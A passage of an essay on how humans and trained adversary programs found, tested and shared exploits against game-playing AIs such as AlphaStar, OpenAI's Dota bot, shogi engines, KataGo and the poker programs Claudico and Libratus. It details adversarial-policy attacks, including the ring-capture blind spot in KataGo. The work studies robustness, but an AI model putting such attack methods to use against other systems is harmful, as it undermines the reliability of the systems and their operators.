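Those limits were loose at first. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each, first Dario "TLO" Wünsch and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* ranks MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players. Both matches were Protoss against Protoss on a single map, although TLO normally played Zerg. AlphaStar did not have to move a camera to see the parts of the map its units had revealed.

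DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, against MaNa's 390, and credited its wins to better decisions. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) looked at when the actions happened. MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions a minute or more for at least five seconds, without a misplaced click. Professionals in the replays Korzekwa checked usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. Korzekwa concluded that speed had probably decided the match, though he found it hard to separate useful human actions from nervous clicking.

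MaNa also had little chance to learn from his losses, because he faced a different version of the program in each game. The Escapist reported that the human players often spotted a weakness too late to use it, and then never met the same version again.

### How MaNa won the exhibition game

On 24 January 2019 MaNa played a sixth game, live, against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. This time he found a weakness early enough to use it. He kept threatening AlphaStar's base with a warp prism, a flying transport that can drop troops behind the enemy's defences. AlphaStar's army repeatedly returned to deal with the transport and then left again. The Escapist noted that AlphaStar tended to move its units together, and that MaNa saw this and took advantage of it.

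A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that AlphaStar followed the transport with three oracles, which can't shoot at flying units. A single phoenix, a fighter that can attack flying units, would probably have ended the harassment. MaNa meanwhile built an army of Immortals, heavy ground units well suited to fighting AlphaStar's mass of Stalkers. According to the fan report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), careful scouting and this army won him the game.

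This looks like an exploit, since a competent human would have built something to shoot the transport down, but the new version had also trained for only seven days. Korzekwa notes that earlier versions with about that much training lost 94% of their games against the versions that beat MaNa in December, an Elo gap of nearly 480 points. He thought short training and trouble with the camera were more likely causes of the loss, but he couldn't rule out that the December versions had the same flaw and that MaNa had needed six games to find it. In DeepMind's internal ratings, the camera version was almost level with a similar one that had no camera, but those ratings came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, which may never have tried anything like MaNa's harassment.

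### The ladder test

StarCraft II's online ladder automatically matches players of similar rating. In July 2019 the game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, announced in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that players in Europe could press a button to opt in to playing AlphaStar. They would meet it only if the ordinary matchmaking paired them with it, and the result would count towards their ratings. All games were one against one. The program was frozen, because DeepMind did not use the ladder games for training.

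AlphaStar now played under stricter limits. It could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, and it had to move a camera to get full information about enemy units. It took about 110 milliseconds on average to process what it saw and act, and it decided in advance when to look again, typically after 370 milliseconds. TLO, who advised DeepMind and became a co-author of its paper, said AlphaStar's play no longer felt superhuman.

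Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, argued that the limits still favoured the program. AlphaStar could select its own units anywhere on the map, even outside the camera's view. Liu also compared effective actions, which exclude redundant clicks, in 90 published replays. AlphaStar made 182 effective actions a minute when it played Protoss, while its opponents made 154. Humans used about half of their actions to move the camera, and AlphaStar used about a third. Liu estimated that this left AlphaStar with 58% more actions for everything else. Some of its rating may therefore still reflect quick and accurate control, an advantage that opponents could not have removed by sharing what they knew about its strategy.

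*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*) describes DeepMind's tests of three versions of AlphaStar. The first had only learned to imitate human games. The other two had also trained against other versions of the program, including some trained to find flaws.

| Version | Further training | Games with each race | Standing among ranked European players |
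|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | 30 | Above 84% |
| Mid | 27 days | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days | 30 | Above 99.8% |

The three versions played 360 games in all, about a twentieth as many as OpenAI Five played in the Arena. The final version won 61 of its 90 games.

### How strong AlphaStar was

The ladder's ratings work much like Elo ratings, but the same rating gap predicts a smaller advantage. Under the formula Vinyals and colleagues used, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%, compared with 76% on the Elo scale. They tested the formula on 200 recent games by TLO, whose average rating was 6,336, so it also gives a rough idea of how each version of AlphaStar would have done against him.

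| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Expected score against a player rated 6,336 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 19% |

Each rating is based on only 30 games, so it could easily be off by 250 points in either direction. Even so, the results don't suggest that the program was superhuman. TLO was a good professional, but weaker than MaNa and well short of a world champion. On average, the final version placed in the top 0.15% of the roughly 90,000 people active enough to be ranked on the European server, so about 135 of them were ahead of it. Many of the world's best players were in South Korea and normally played on another server.

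Experts disagreed about the result at the time. In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, the AI researcher Jon Dodge called the program essentially superhuman. Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs, said it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level", a view the ratings support.

### Why DeepMind hid the program

Blizzard said DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaStar did when players "use their usual mix of strategies". People who know they are facing a program may try odd tricks, give up early or play for an audience, as some probably did in the Arena. Hiding AlphaStar's identity made its games comparable with those that determined other players' ratings. Strong human players often use anonymous names too, so anonymity was not a special privilege.

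Anonymity also made any weaknesses in AlphaStar harder to exploit. To develop an exploit, players need to know which of their games were against the program, compare notes, and then try the idea again on the same opponent. On the ladder, they could rarely tell which games were against AlphaStar and could almost never test an idea on it again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions "do not directly measure" how vulnerable AlphaStar was to exploitation under repeated play.

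A good exploit known to only a few opponents would hardly have affected AlphaStar's rating. Humans won 29 of the final version's 90 games, or 32%. Suppose ten of the 90 opponents had known an exploit that won nine games in ten, and had somehow recognised the program in time to use it. They would have won about nine of their games instead of three, raising the human total from 29 to about 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

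In *AlphaStar paper is out*, a discussion on Blizzard's forum, one player called the ratings a high-water mark that would fall quickly once people knew what they were facing. The player added that studying AlphaStar's games would be perfectly fair, since the program had learned from 971,000 human ones. Another wrote that it would need to play thousands of games before opponents could begin to learn its habits. Human professionals have to keep winning after their rivals have learned theirs. But the players had no results from informed opponents, so the prediction that the ratings would fall was untested.

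### How players found the accounts

Players started looking for AlphaStar as soon as Blizzard announced the test. Gong (2019) reported in *Where's AlphaStar?* that they had picked out three suspicious accounts within three weeks. All three had "barcode" names, made of capital I's and small l's that look almost identical on screen. Two had won 53 games and the third had won 52. Each had played 60 games over a similar period, a pattern players could have noticed only by comparing accounts.

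Replays that players shared on Reddit provided further evidence, because they showed no control groups, which skilled humans use to select units with one key. One Reddit user suggested that the program didn't use them because it gave its commands directly through the game's software. Liu's account of the interface supports this, since AlphaStar picked units from a list and didn't need the keys.

Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games, became suspicious near the end of a match when his opponent, in a lost position, lifted buildings off the ground and dropped workers into Lowko's base to fight. When he watched the replay afterwards, he saw that his opponent had not used control groups. Korzekwa found no clear case of anyone recognising AlphaStar in time to change how they played.

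The accounts' 88% win rate made AlphaStar look stronger than it was. The accounts started without a rating, so many of their early opponents were much weaker. The final version started near the level the middle version had reached and won only 68%.

According to Vinyals and colleagues, players identified the middle version after 50 games, and DeepMind ended that part of the test after 60, while the version's rating was still rising. For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and switched between them regularly. Each account started with a rating drawn at random from the range of the middle version's estimated ratings. This would have made the ladder's own ratings misleading, so DeepMind calculated the final ratings itself from the results and the opponents' strength.

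The players' main collective success against AlphaStar was finding its accounts, which no single opponent could have done. They did it by combining match records and replays from many people. But the discovery did not help them win, because they couldn't choose to play those accounts, and DeepMind soon moved the program to others.

### The weaknesses players noticed

Several observers independently described similar mistakes. Korzekwa saw ladder versions wall themselves into their own base with buildings, crowd their units into dangerous bottlenecks, and persist with a failing strategy. The LessWrong commenter thought these versions scouted too little and did not switch to new kinds of unit during a game. *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, a later academic study of the replays, also lists scouting, planning and changes of tactics among the program's limitations.

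Air power is the most promising candidate for an exploit. Raza Sekha, a British professional, described a game in which AlphaStar lost to an army of only flying units. A player on Blizzard's forum described another in which AlphaStar had nearly beaten a Protoss opponent but withdrew without destroying a remaining base. The opponent gathered an air fleet there while AlphaStar kept making ground units that can't hit aircraft. Both games fit the reports of poor scouting and resemble AlphaStar's failure to deal with MaNa's transport.

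These accounts can't show how often such a plan would work. People remember and share a program's strangest games, and the replays come from three versions of very different strength. Some of the silliest mistakes may come from the first, which only imitated humans. Liu examined the final version's games and still thought it was easy to attack with novel tactics. But DeepMind published the ladder replays only after the test was over, so he and other players, like Lee Sedol's study group in 2016, had games to examine but no program to try their ideas on.

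*AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post on the ladder results, reports that the professional player MaNa said in October 2019 that he could still spot some of the program's weaknesses. The forum discussion also describes a game in which the Italian professional Reynor built early bunkers, which are fortified shelters for soldiers, close to AlphaStar's base. The program hardly reacted. When Reynor removed the bunkers, AlphaStar expanded to a distant site and left the obvious nearby one empty.

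### Serral's games, and the test nobody ran

In early November 2019, visitors to Blizzard's convention, BlizzCon, could play AlphaStar openly. *Take That, Humans!* describes them queuing up to play it and losing. Joona Sotala of Finland, known as Serral, the 2018 world champion, played it that weekend. Fans reported that he lost 4–1, but that he could not use his own equipment or set up his usual keyboard shortcuts. They disagreed about which races he and AlphaStar had played.

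Professionals depend on those shortcuts to control their armies, so Serral may have been playing well below his normal strength. Even a player with an equal chance of winning each game would lose at least four out of five about 19% of the time. The result therefore does not show that AlphaStar was better than the best humans. It is weak evidence against some fans' belief that any professional who knew he was facing the program would beat it every time, since Serral knew and had five games to adjust.

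DeepMind considered the StarCraft challenge complete and did not follow the blind test with an open one. A second round could have matched the same frozen program against opponents of the same strength who had been given its replays and a few weeks to practise against it and share ideas. If preparation had raised the humans' success rate from 32% to 50%, another 90 games would probably have been enough to show the difference. Half the players could have prepared alone, to separate the effect of sharing ideas from that of practice.

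AlphaStar would have suited such an experiment because it was not far ahead of its opponents, so even a modest improvement in their play would have changed the results. But success would have been weaker evidence about superhuman programs, because more than a hundred Europeans already had higher ratings than AlphaStar without help from a crowd.

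## How players find a weakness and pass it on

AlphaStar's opponents noticed several possible weaknesses but could not test them on the program again. In OpenAI's Arena, one team apparently found a method that worked repeatedly, but hardly anyone else could carry it out. An exploit helps a large group only if somebody tries many things until one wins, repeats it to see whether it keeps winning, and describes it well enough for players who would never have found it themselves to use it.

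Finding a method that works usually takes far more work than confirming it or teaching it to others. Suppose a program loses one game in 100 by chance, and players try 1,000 odd tactics against it, once each. About ten tactics will win by luck. If one more tactic exploits a real flaw and wins 80% of the time, it will probably win too, but its single win will look like the others. When the players try the eleven winning tactics again, the real exploit has an 80% chance of a second win, while there is only about a one-in-ten chance that any of the lucky tactics wins again. Another round or two leaves little doubt about which tactic is the real exploit. The players needed 1,000 games to find the exploit and about 30 to recognise it, and a newcomer who hears about it needs only enough practice to carry it out.

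Players must try different tactics, because a thousand people playing sensible, normal games mostly repeat the same test. The program must also stay the same between attempts. Otherwise, if a winning tactic fails the next time, players can't tell whether the first win was luck or the flaw is gone.

### A thousand games against the 2017 Dota bot

Two years before the Arena, OpenAI built a bot for one-against-one Dota 2. Each player controls one hero and wins by killing the enemy hero twice or destroying a tower, a building that shoots at attackers. Like OpenAI Five, the bot learned by self-play.

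In August 2017, OpenAI's Dota 2 bot went undefeated for a week against many top professionals, according to the company's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017). It won 10–0 against the professional Arteezy, 6–0 against SumaiL, whom OpenAI considered the best one-against-one player, and, on stage at The International, 2–0 against the former world champion Dendi.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a fuller account published five days later, shows that professionals had won some games. On the Monday, a player called Pajkatt won one game out of three by buying a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. He baited the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand because OpenAI had limited its training to a few dozen combinations of items that did not include this one. The developers added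 the combination and kept training the bot.

SumaiL called Thursday's version unbeatable, but he won two of three games against Wednesday's. Three games are weak evidence, but the daily improvements were probably modest, since Friday's version won 60% of its games against Thursday's, an advantage of about 70 Elo points.

OpenAI also let players at The International try to beat the bot any way they liked. They played more than 1,000 games, over 30 times as many as the professionals had played that week, and found three kinds of exploit.

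| Method | How it won | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Creep pulling | The bot's creeps chased the player, and its tower gradually fell | Knowing where to stand and when |
| Two cheap items that give a speed advantage | An early kill, then a second one | Enough to use the head start |
| Early "razes" | Three to five hits with a spell in quick succession | Very high |

Creep pulling was the strangest of the three. Creeps will chase an enemy hero who comes close enough. The player waited where the bot's creeps appear, far behind its front tower, and drew each new wave away. Eventually dozens of creeps were following the player around the map. Without its usual protection from creeps, the tower slowly lost its health. Self-play would rarely have produced this situation, because walking deep into enemy territory at the start of a game normally wastes time.

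The raze method was closer to ordinary strong play. A raze is a spell that hits a small area at a fixed distance, so landing several in a row on a moving hero is hard. OpenAI reports that several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it. At the time, 58% of players were rated below 3,000, so most people could have understood the method and still failed to carry it out.

Strange tactics did not always confuse the bot. The Dota personality SirActionSlacks tried to distract it with a rush of couriers, but this failed.

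OpenAI did not report how many games the visitors won, when each method first appeared, or whether it updated the bot during the event, so the results can't show how quickly the methods spread. Some players may have copied a winner they had just watched, while others may have had the same idea independently. The visitors were less skilled than the professionals, but they played far more games and had good reason to try odd strategies. The professionals played only about 30 games between them and mostly tried to play well.

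### Shogi professionals and the hunt for errors

Players who have a copy of the program can also hunt for errors in private. Professionals in Japan could do this before the 2014 and 2015 matches of the Denou-sen (電王戦), a match series in shogi, a relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The developers could not change their programs after a qualifying tournament, and the professionals practised against these fixed versions for months. A professional who found an opening that led the program into a mistake could try it again at home, and the developer could not repair the flaw before the match.

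In 2015 Chikara Akutsu, an eighth-dan professional (the second-highest rank), beat a program called AWAKE. Taiga Yano's student thesis *戦略的状況において事前情報はプレーヤーの行動に影響を及ぼすか* (2018) describes how Akutsu and other professionals targeted errors in the programs with moves that would be unthinkable in their normal games.

Yano also cites Takuya Nagase's win over the program Selene in March 2015. A shogi piece that reaches the far end of the board may promote. Promotion gives a bishop extra moves and takes none away, so players almost always promote it. Nagase declined to, and the unusual move caused an error that won him the game. He said afterwards that he had wanted to skip the middle of the game, where programs are strongest, and that the opening had left the standard lines.

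Neither practice nor odd moves guaranteed success. In 2014 the professionals lost four games out of five, even though they could train against the programs beforehand. In 2012 Kunio Yonenaga, a retired champion, lost to the program Bonkras after opening with a strange king move meant to take it out of its stored openings. *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May, 2016)* (Takizawa, 2016) reports that Takayuki Yamazaki studied a copy of the program Ponanza before their match and still lost both games. The rules for that match, the 2016 Denou-sen, required the version of the program from the qualifying tournament, apart from improvements made during a set period.

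Rematches against an unchanged program had mixed results. Kohei Funae lost to a program called Tsutsukana in April 2013 and beat the same version in December. Tatsuya Sugai lost to another, Shueso, in March 2014 and lost again in July, in a game that lasted almost 20 hours. A player with more time to study an unchanged program may find a flaw, but must then reach a position where it matters.

Yano objects to the way Nagase and Akutsu won. He accepts that players should prepare for a particular opponent, but not that they should use trick moves. He thinks the professionals were avoiding a real contest, perhaps because advance publicity about the programs had intimidated them. He tested the idea with a simple card game in which one player bets and the other decides whether to call. People holding the weaker card called 71.5% of the time against other people, but only 43% of the time against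 a program they had been told was hard to outguess.

The experiment only weakly supports his view of the shogi matches. Only 12 people faced that decision against a human and 10 against the program, and individuals differed greatly. The program also followed an equilibrium strategy, against which calling and folding with the weaker card earn the same on average, so the cautious players lost nothing by folding more often. In shogi, by contrast, avoiding the program's strengths helped. Hiroyuki Miura relied on trusted openings against a program in 2013, when the other approach was open to him, and lost.

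Whether a win through an exploit is "proper" depends on what the match is meant to test. It counts fully if the aim is to see whether a human can beat a particular program under agreed rules, since the program chose all its own moves, but it is weak evidence of who plays better shogi. The conditions also favoured the humans, because the developers were not allowed to prepare an answer to the trick, as a human opponent could have.

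Some observers treated the results as a measure of strength. In April 2015, George (2015) predicted in *Human Shogi players still stronger than computer*, a post on a forum for chess programmers, that computers would need a few more years to beat the best player. Hitoshi Matsubara, who led a Japanese project to build a program that could beat top professionals, ended the project that autumn because he considered its goal met. In *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言*, Matsubara (2015) cites an analysis that found programs had caught up by February. He explains that this meant they would probably win more than half of a long series, and notes that no such series against a top professional had taken place. AWAKE was one of a generation of programs about as good as the best humans, so beating it was a smaller feat than beating today's programs.

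### How a machine found KataGo's blind spot

KataGo was much further ahead of humans when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a second program, which they called an adversary, purely to beat it. One of them, Michael Dennis, had already constructed a board position that KataGo handled badly, which gave them the idea for the project. But to win, the adversary had to find out how to reach a useful position from an empty board, using only legal moves.

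The adversary's training differed from self-play in two ways. First, it always played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play good Go. Second, when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, even to moves that no sensible opponent would play. This required a copy of KataGo, but not access to the numbers inside its network.

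The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones whenever the adversary won often enough. They had a long series of opponents available because KataGo's developers had published its whole training history.

The adversary first found a way to exploit the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and human players then usually agree on which stones are doomed and remove them. The computer rules in these games leave every stone on the board, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. KataGo passed while a few of the adversary's doomed stones were still in its territory, so those areas didn't count. The adversary then passed too and won on points. After only about 20 days of computing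 on one graphics processor, it won 99.9% of its games this way against KataGo playing without search.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the corrected program, and this time it exposed a flaw in how KataGo played Go.

A beginner needs only a few rules to understand how the new method works. Players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

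The adversary makes a small group in an area that KataGo is likely to surround. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up in a ring. The adversary then gradually closes in on the ring from outside, leaving it with enemy stones on both sides. KataGo now has to make eyes, break out or capture something before the ring runs out of liberties. A competent human would count the liberties and see the danger, but KataGo continues to treat the ring as safe and plays elsewhere. The adversary eventually fills the last liberty and captures so many stones that KataGo loses the game.

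KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The researchers compared the network's internal activity in ring positions and in almost identical positions where one stone broke the ring. They found a clear difference in a few parts of a single layer. This shows where the network starts to process the ring differently, but not why it misjudges the position.

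### More search did not remove the flaw

KataGo chooses moves using a neural network, and it can also search through possible continuations before each move. Search is usually measured in visits, each of which is roughly one position examined. Without search, the version that the researchers attacked was about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. With 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than any human.

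| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These results are against the original program, without the fix for early passing. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, so in the last row KataGo searched almost 17,000 times as much. At that setting, a move takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, which is still above half.

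Search helped less than one might expect because the network guides it. The search spends most of its time on continuations that the network rates highly, and it uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network evaluates a ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine moves that save it. With enough visits, KataGo's search sometimes reaches the capture itself, which fits the gradual fall in the adversary's win rate.

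The adversary played Go so badly that amateurs beat it, including novices on KGS, an online Go server where the researchers made it available for a month. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, so no set of Elo ratings can describe all these results. A 97.3% score against KataGo would put the adversary more than 600 points above it, while losses to novices would put the adversary far below.

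This also explains why ordinary strong play had not exposed the flaw. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019 as an opponent and to analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. Someone trying to play well would not let KataGo take a large area and then spend many moves surrounding stones that looked safe. Anyone who checked such a plan with KataGo would have seen their chance of winning estimated at almost zero.

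Self-play did not expose the flaw either. If a ring appeared, both copies of KataGo would rate it as safe, so the side that could attack it would play elsewhere. Wang and colleagues expected easy exploits to be rare in KataGo because self-play tends to find them first and train them away. Several simple attacks they programmed by hand did not work well against the corrected version.

The successful search used as much computing as one data-centre graphics processor could do in 2,223 days, or about six years. That was only 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

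### How people learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to use their method himself. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games on KGS against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by someone outside the group, and he also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

In one game Pelrine gave the bot nine extra stones at the start and still won. A human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anybody. Shin Jinseo needed two extra stones himself to beat KataGo in 2026, and differences in versions or settings can't explain an eleven-stone gap between the two players' results. Pelrine was relying on one particular mistake that the bot would make however large its lead.

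Pelrine was a member of the team, so his success alone would not prove that the method could spread. But the researchers also published their code and many of the games, and other people learned the attack from them. Wang and colleagues list independent human wins against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Nobody is known to have found the flaw without the machine, so these wins show that humans can use an exploit that they had failed to find in years of ordinary play.

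Humans could use the attack more flexibly than the adversary that found the weakness. When the researchers tried the adversary on other programs without retraining it, it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it kept getting its opponents' moves wrong. Pelrine had learned a general plan, which people worked out from what the winning games had in common: get the program to build a ring, surround the ring, and avoid provoking a defence too early. He could adjust when the program did something new.

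### What makes a method easy to copy

| | Dota bot, 2017 | AWAKE and Selene, 2015 | KataGo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searched | Visitors to a tournament | Professionals with practice copies | A program trained against KataGo |
| Effort | Over 1,000 public games | Months of private practice | 2,223 processor-days |
| Skill needed to use the method | Low to very high, depending on the method | Enough to reach the right position | Enough Go to build and surround the ring |
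| Was the program frozen? | OpenAI retrained it during the week and did not say whether the public version changed | Yes | Yes, for each released version |

A method spreads most easily when the hard part is thinking of it. Creep pulling is mostly a matter of knowing the trick, whereas a player who knows about early razes still has to hit a moving target several times in a few seconds. Split-pushing against OpenAI Five was hard to copy for the same reason. Methods are easier to copy in Go because a player can think before every move and needs no special speed or accuracy to place a stone.

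A method is also easier to pass on if it tolerates small mistakes. An exploit that depends on an exact sequence of moves fails as soon as the program chooses a different reply. The attack on KataGo worked from many positions, so Pelrine did not have to memorise a game. Nagase's refusal to promote his bishop was easy to copy, but a player first had to reach a position where it would provoke the error, against a program that played at professional level until then.

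The number of attempts matters less when they are aimed at finding a weakness. Millions of ordinary games against KataGo would have been poor evidence that it had no serious flaw, because nearly all the players were trying to play well. The adversary was trained only to beat KataGo, and every game gave it feedback on its progress. Visitors to The International were also free to play badly by normal standards, and they found three ways to beat the bot there in about a thousand games. A crowd that wants to find exploits should therefore encourage its members to try different and apparently foolish ideas, and keep records so that others can repeat the ones that win.

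Players also have to share a weakness before developers fix it. Pajkatt's early wand was useful for only a few days, because OpenAI could retrain its bot between matches. The shogi professionals did not face this problem, and anyone who keeps an old copy of KataGo can still beat it with the original attack. Newer versions were trained on ring positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a retrained adversary still won 65% of its games against one of them at 4,096 visits.

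Keeping a program private gives it only limited protection. Players who could not download FineArt, a program owned by the Chinese company Tencent, beat it with a method that a computer had found by analyzing KataGo. If two programs learned in similar ways and share a flaw, people can run the computationally intensive search on the one they can copy and then use the result against the other.

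## How developers repair weaknesses, and whether repairs hold

Developers may take one night or several years to remove the flaw behind an exploit, and a repair that stops one version of the exploit can leave close variants working. The effect of quick repairs is clearest in poker, where teams of professionals played long matches against two programs from Carnegie Mellon University. They beat Claudico in 2015 but lost heavily in 2017 to Libratus, which repaired part of its strategy every night.

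### Claudico's rounding errors

Both matches used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear in stages, with four rounds of betting. "No-limit" means players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each player started every hand with 20,000 chips, and the big blind, the larger of two forced opening bets, was 100. Players measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands.

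The professionals prepared as a team, but each played a separate two-player game, so an exact equilibrium strategy would have been safe against all of them. Nobody can compute one for a game with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so the developers computed an approximate equilibrium for a smaller version of the game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only certain bet sizes.

Claudico played 80,000 hands against Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk between 24 April and 8 May 2015. The humans won 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Ganzfried, who helped build the program, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) that the result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also puts it on the very edge of significance. The match is therefore only moderate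 evidence that the four were better than Claudico, but it clearly exposed the program's flaws.

The most serious flaw came from bets that did not exist in the smaller game. When an opponent made one, Claudico treated it as one of the two nearest sizes it knew, choosing between them at random. If the bet was a fraction x of the pot and the nearest sizes were A and B, it chose A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

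A bet of 100 into a pot of 500 is 0.2 of the pot. If the nearest sizes were no bet (A = 0) and a quarter of the pot (B = 0.25), the formula would give a one-in-six chance that Claudico responds as if its opponent had not bet.

Such errors could build up during a hand until Claudico was badly wrong about the size of the pot. In one hand it had put in nearly 10,000 chips but was playing as if it had put in about 7,000. It folded with about a 33% chance of winning against its opponent's cards, although it needed only about 25% to justify calling. Polk considered this Claudico's biggest weakness. Opponents who knew about it could choose awkward bet sizes to exploit it.

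Noam Brown, who built both programs with his supervisor Tuomas Sandholm and others, later attributed much of the humans' margin to a different exploit. Claudico sometimes "limped", meaning it matched the big blind at the start of a hand instead of raising or folding, and the humans raised when it did. This is hard to reconcile with Ganzfried's understanding, from the players' own analysis, that Claudico had made money overall on the hands it limped.

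The developers also made one repair by hand during the match. Claudico sometimes bluffed with enormous bets but chose poor hands for it, because it did not account for how its own cards changed the chance that the opponent held a very strong hand. Ganzfried and his colleagues stopped it from making these bets in the final round. Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that, by the players' analysis, the big bets had been making money, so the repair may have made the program weaker even though it fixed a theoretical fault.

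### Libratus and its nightly repairs

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Kim, Les, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each player individually. If the two sides were equally skilled, luck would produce a result this extreme in only about one in 5,000 such matches, based on the significance level reported in Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

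In the last two betting rounds, Libratus avoided Claudico's rounding errors by using the exact size of each human bet to compute a new strategy for the rest of the hand. In a small version of poker where the researchers could measure exploitability precisely, this method reduced exploitability from 1.465 big blinds per hand to 0.119. Libratus also changed all its bet sizes in these rounds by a random amount of up to 8% from hand to hand, so the humans could not prepare for fixed sizes.

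In the first two rounds, there were too many possible continuations for Libratus to recompute, so it usually still rounded bet sizes. Its strategy included responses to opening raises to 2.5 or 3 big blinds, but it treated a raise to 2.75 as 3. To repair this gap, at the end of each day the program ranked the bet sizes the four humans had used in the first round by how often they had used them and how far each was from a size already in its strategy. It then picked three and computed responses to them overnight. If a calculation had converged enough by morning, Libratus added the result to its strategy.

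Libratus used the humans' bets to decide which parts of its strategy to improve, then computed an approximate equilibrium response that would work against anyone. It mostly did not try to exploit the humans in return. Sandholm and Brown (2017) say in *Science AMA Series* that it never looked at its opponents' cards, even when the rules revealed them.

The four professionals could talk strategy and study the hands they had played. Brown and Sandholm don't record how the players divided the search for weaknesses, but Brown told Pempus in *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max* that one day they re-raised with 80% of their hands, because they suspected from their data that Libratus responded badly to one size of re-raise. Brown thought the pattern was noise. The players had also correctly noticed that Libratus handled certain opening sizes poorly, which Brown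 called "a fairly substantial hole".

Such mistakes are easy to make in poker. The published significance level implies that a single hand's result typically varies by about 14 big blinds. Over a day's 6,000 hands, luck alone would typically shift the average by about 18 big blinds per 100 hands, which is more than Libratus's winning margin.

If an opening bet size gained a human half a big blind per use, the players would need about 3,000 uses before the average gain was two standard errors above zero. The four of them would get there in one day if they all used it whenever they acted first, which happened in half the hands. One player testing it alone would need four days. The players could spot a weakness sooner by watching how the program responded than by tracking results, but sharing data would still have helped a great deal.

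The players' coordination also helped Libratus, because the program counted all four players' bets together. When they all adopted a promising bet size, they raised its priority in that night's repairs. By the time the humans had good evidence of a weakness, Libratus might already be repairing it.

### What a frozen Libratus would have shown

Towards the end of the first week, the humans had brought the match almost back to even. If they were level after seven days, Libratus must have won about 22 big blinds per 100 hands over the rest of the match. Luck would produce a difference that large between the two periods in only about 1 in 100 matches, though this figure understates the role of luck because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the results. Brown credited the repairs for the change. The timing fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, since the humans may also have tired or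 lost chips on tests like the re-raising experiment.

Nobody tested Libratus without the repairs, but there are reasons to think it would still have won. The repairs affected only early betting, while much of the program's strength came from recomputing its strategy later in the hand. To cancel its margin of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands with opening bets alone, the humans would have needed to gain about 0.3 big blinds every time they acted first, which is a lot to gain from the program treating a raise to 2.75 as a raise to 3.

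On the other hand, the humans were nearly level after a week, with two more weeks to go. If the program had been frozen, they could have kept exploiting every real hole they found while they looked for others. Larger holes probably existed, too. Brown guessed that a perfect equilibrium player would beat Libratus by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands, but possibly by as little as 5 or as much as 50. An opponent who specifically targeted its flaws could win at least as much.

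Libratus would most likely have won by less if its strategy had stayed fixed during the match. Such a win would have shown that four experts could not find enough flaws in one strategy to beat it in 120,000 hands. Because Libratus fixed flaws as the match went on, it only had to do so faster than the experts could find and exploit them, which is easier for a program to achieve.

### Training against exploiters

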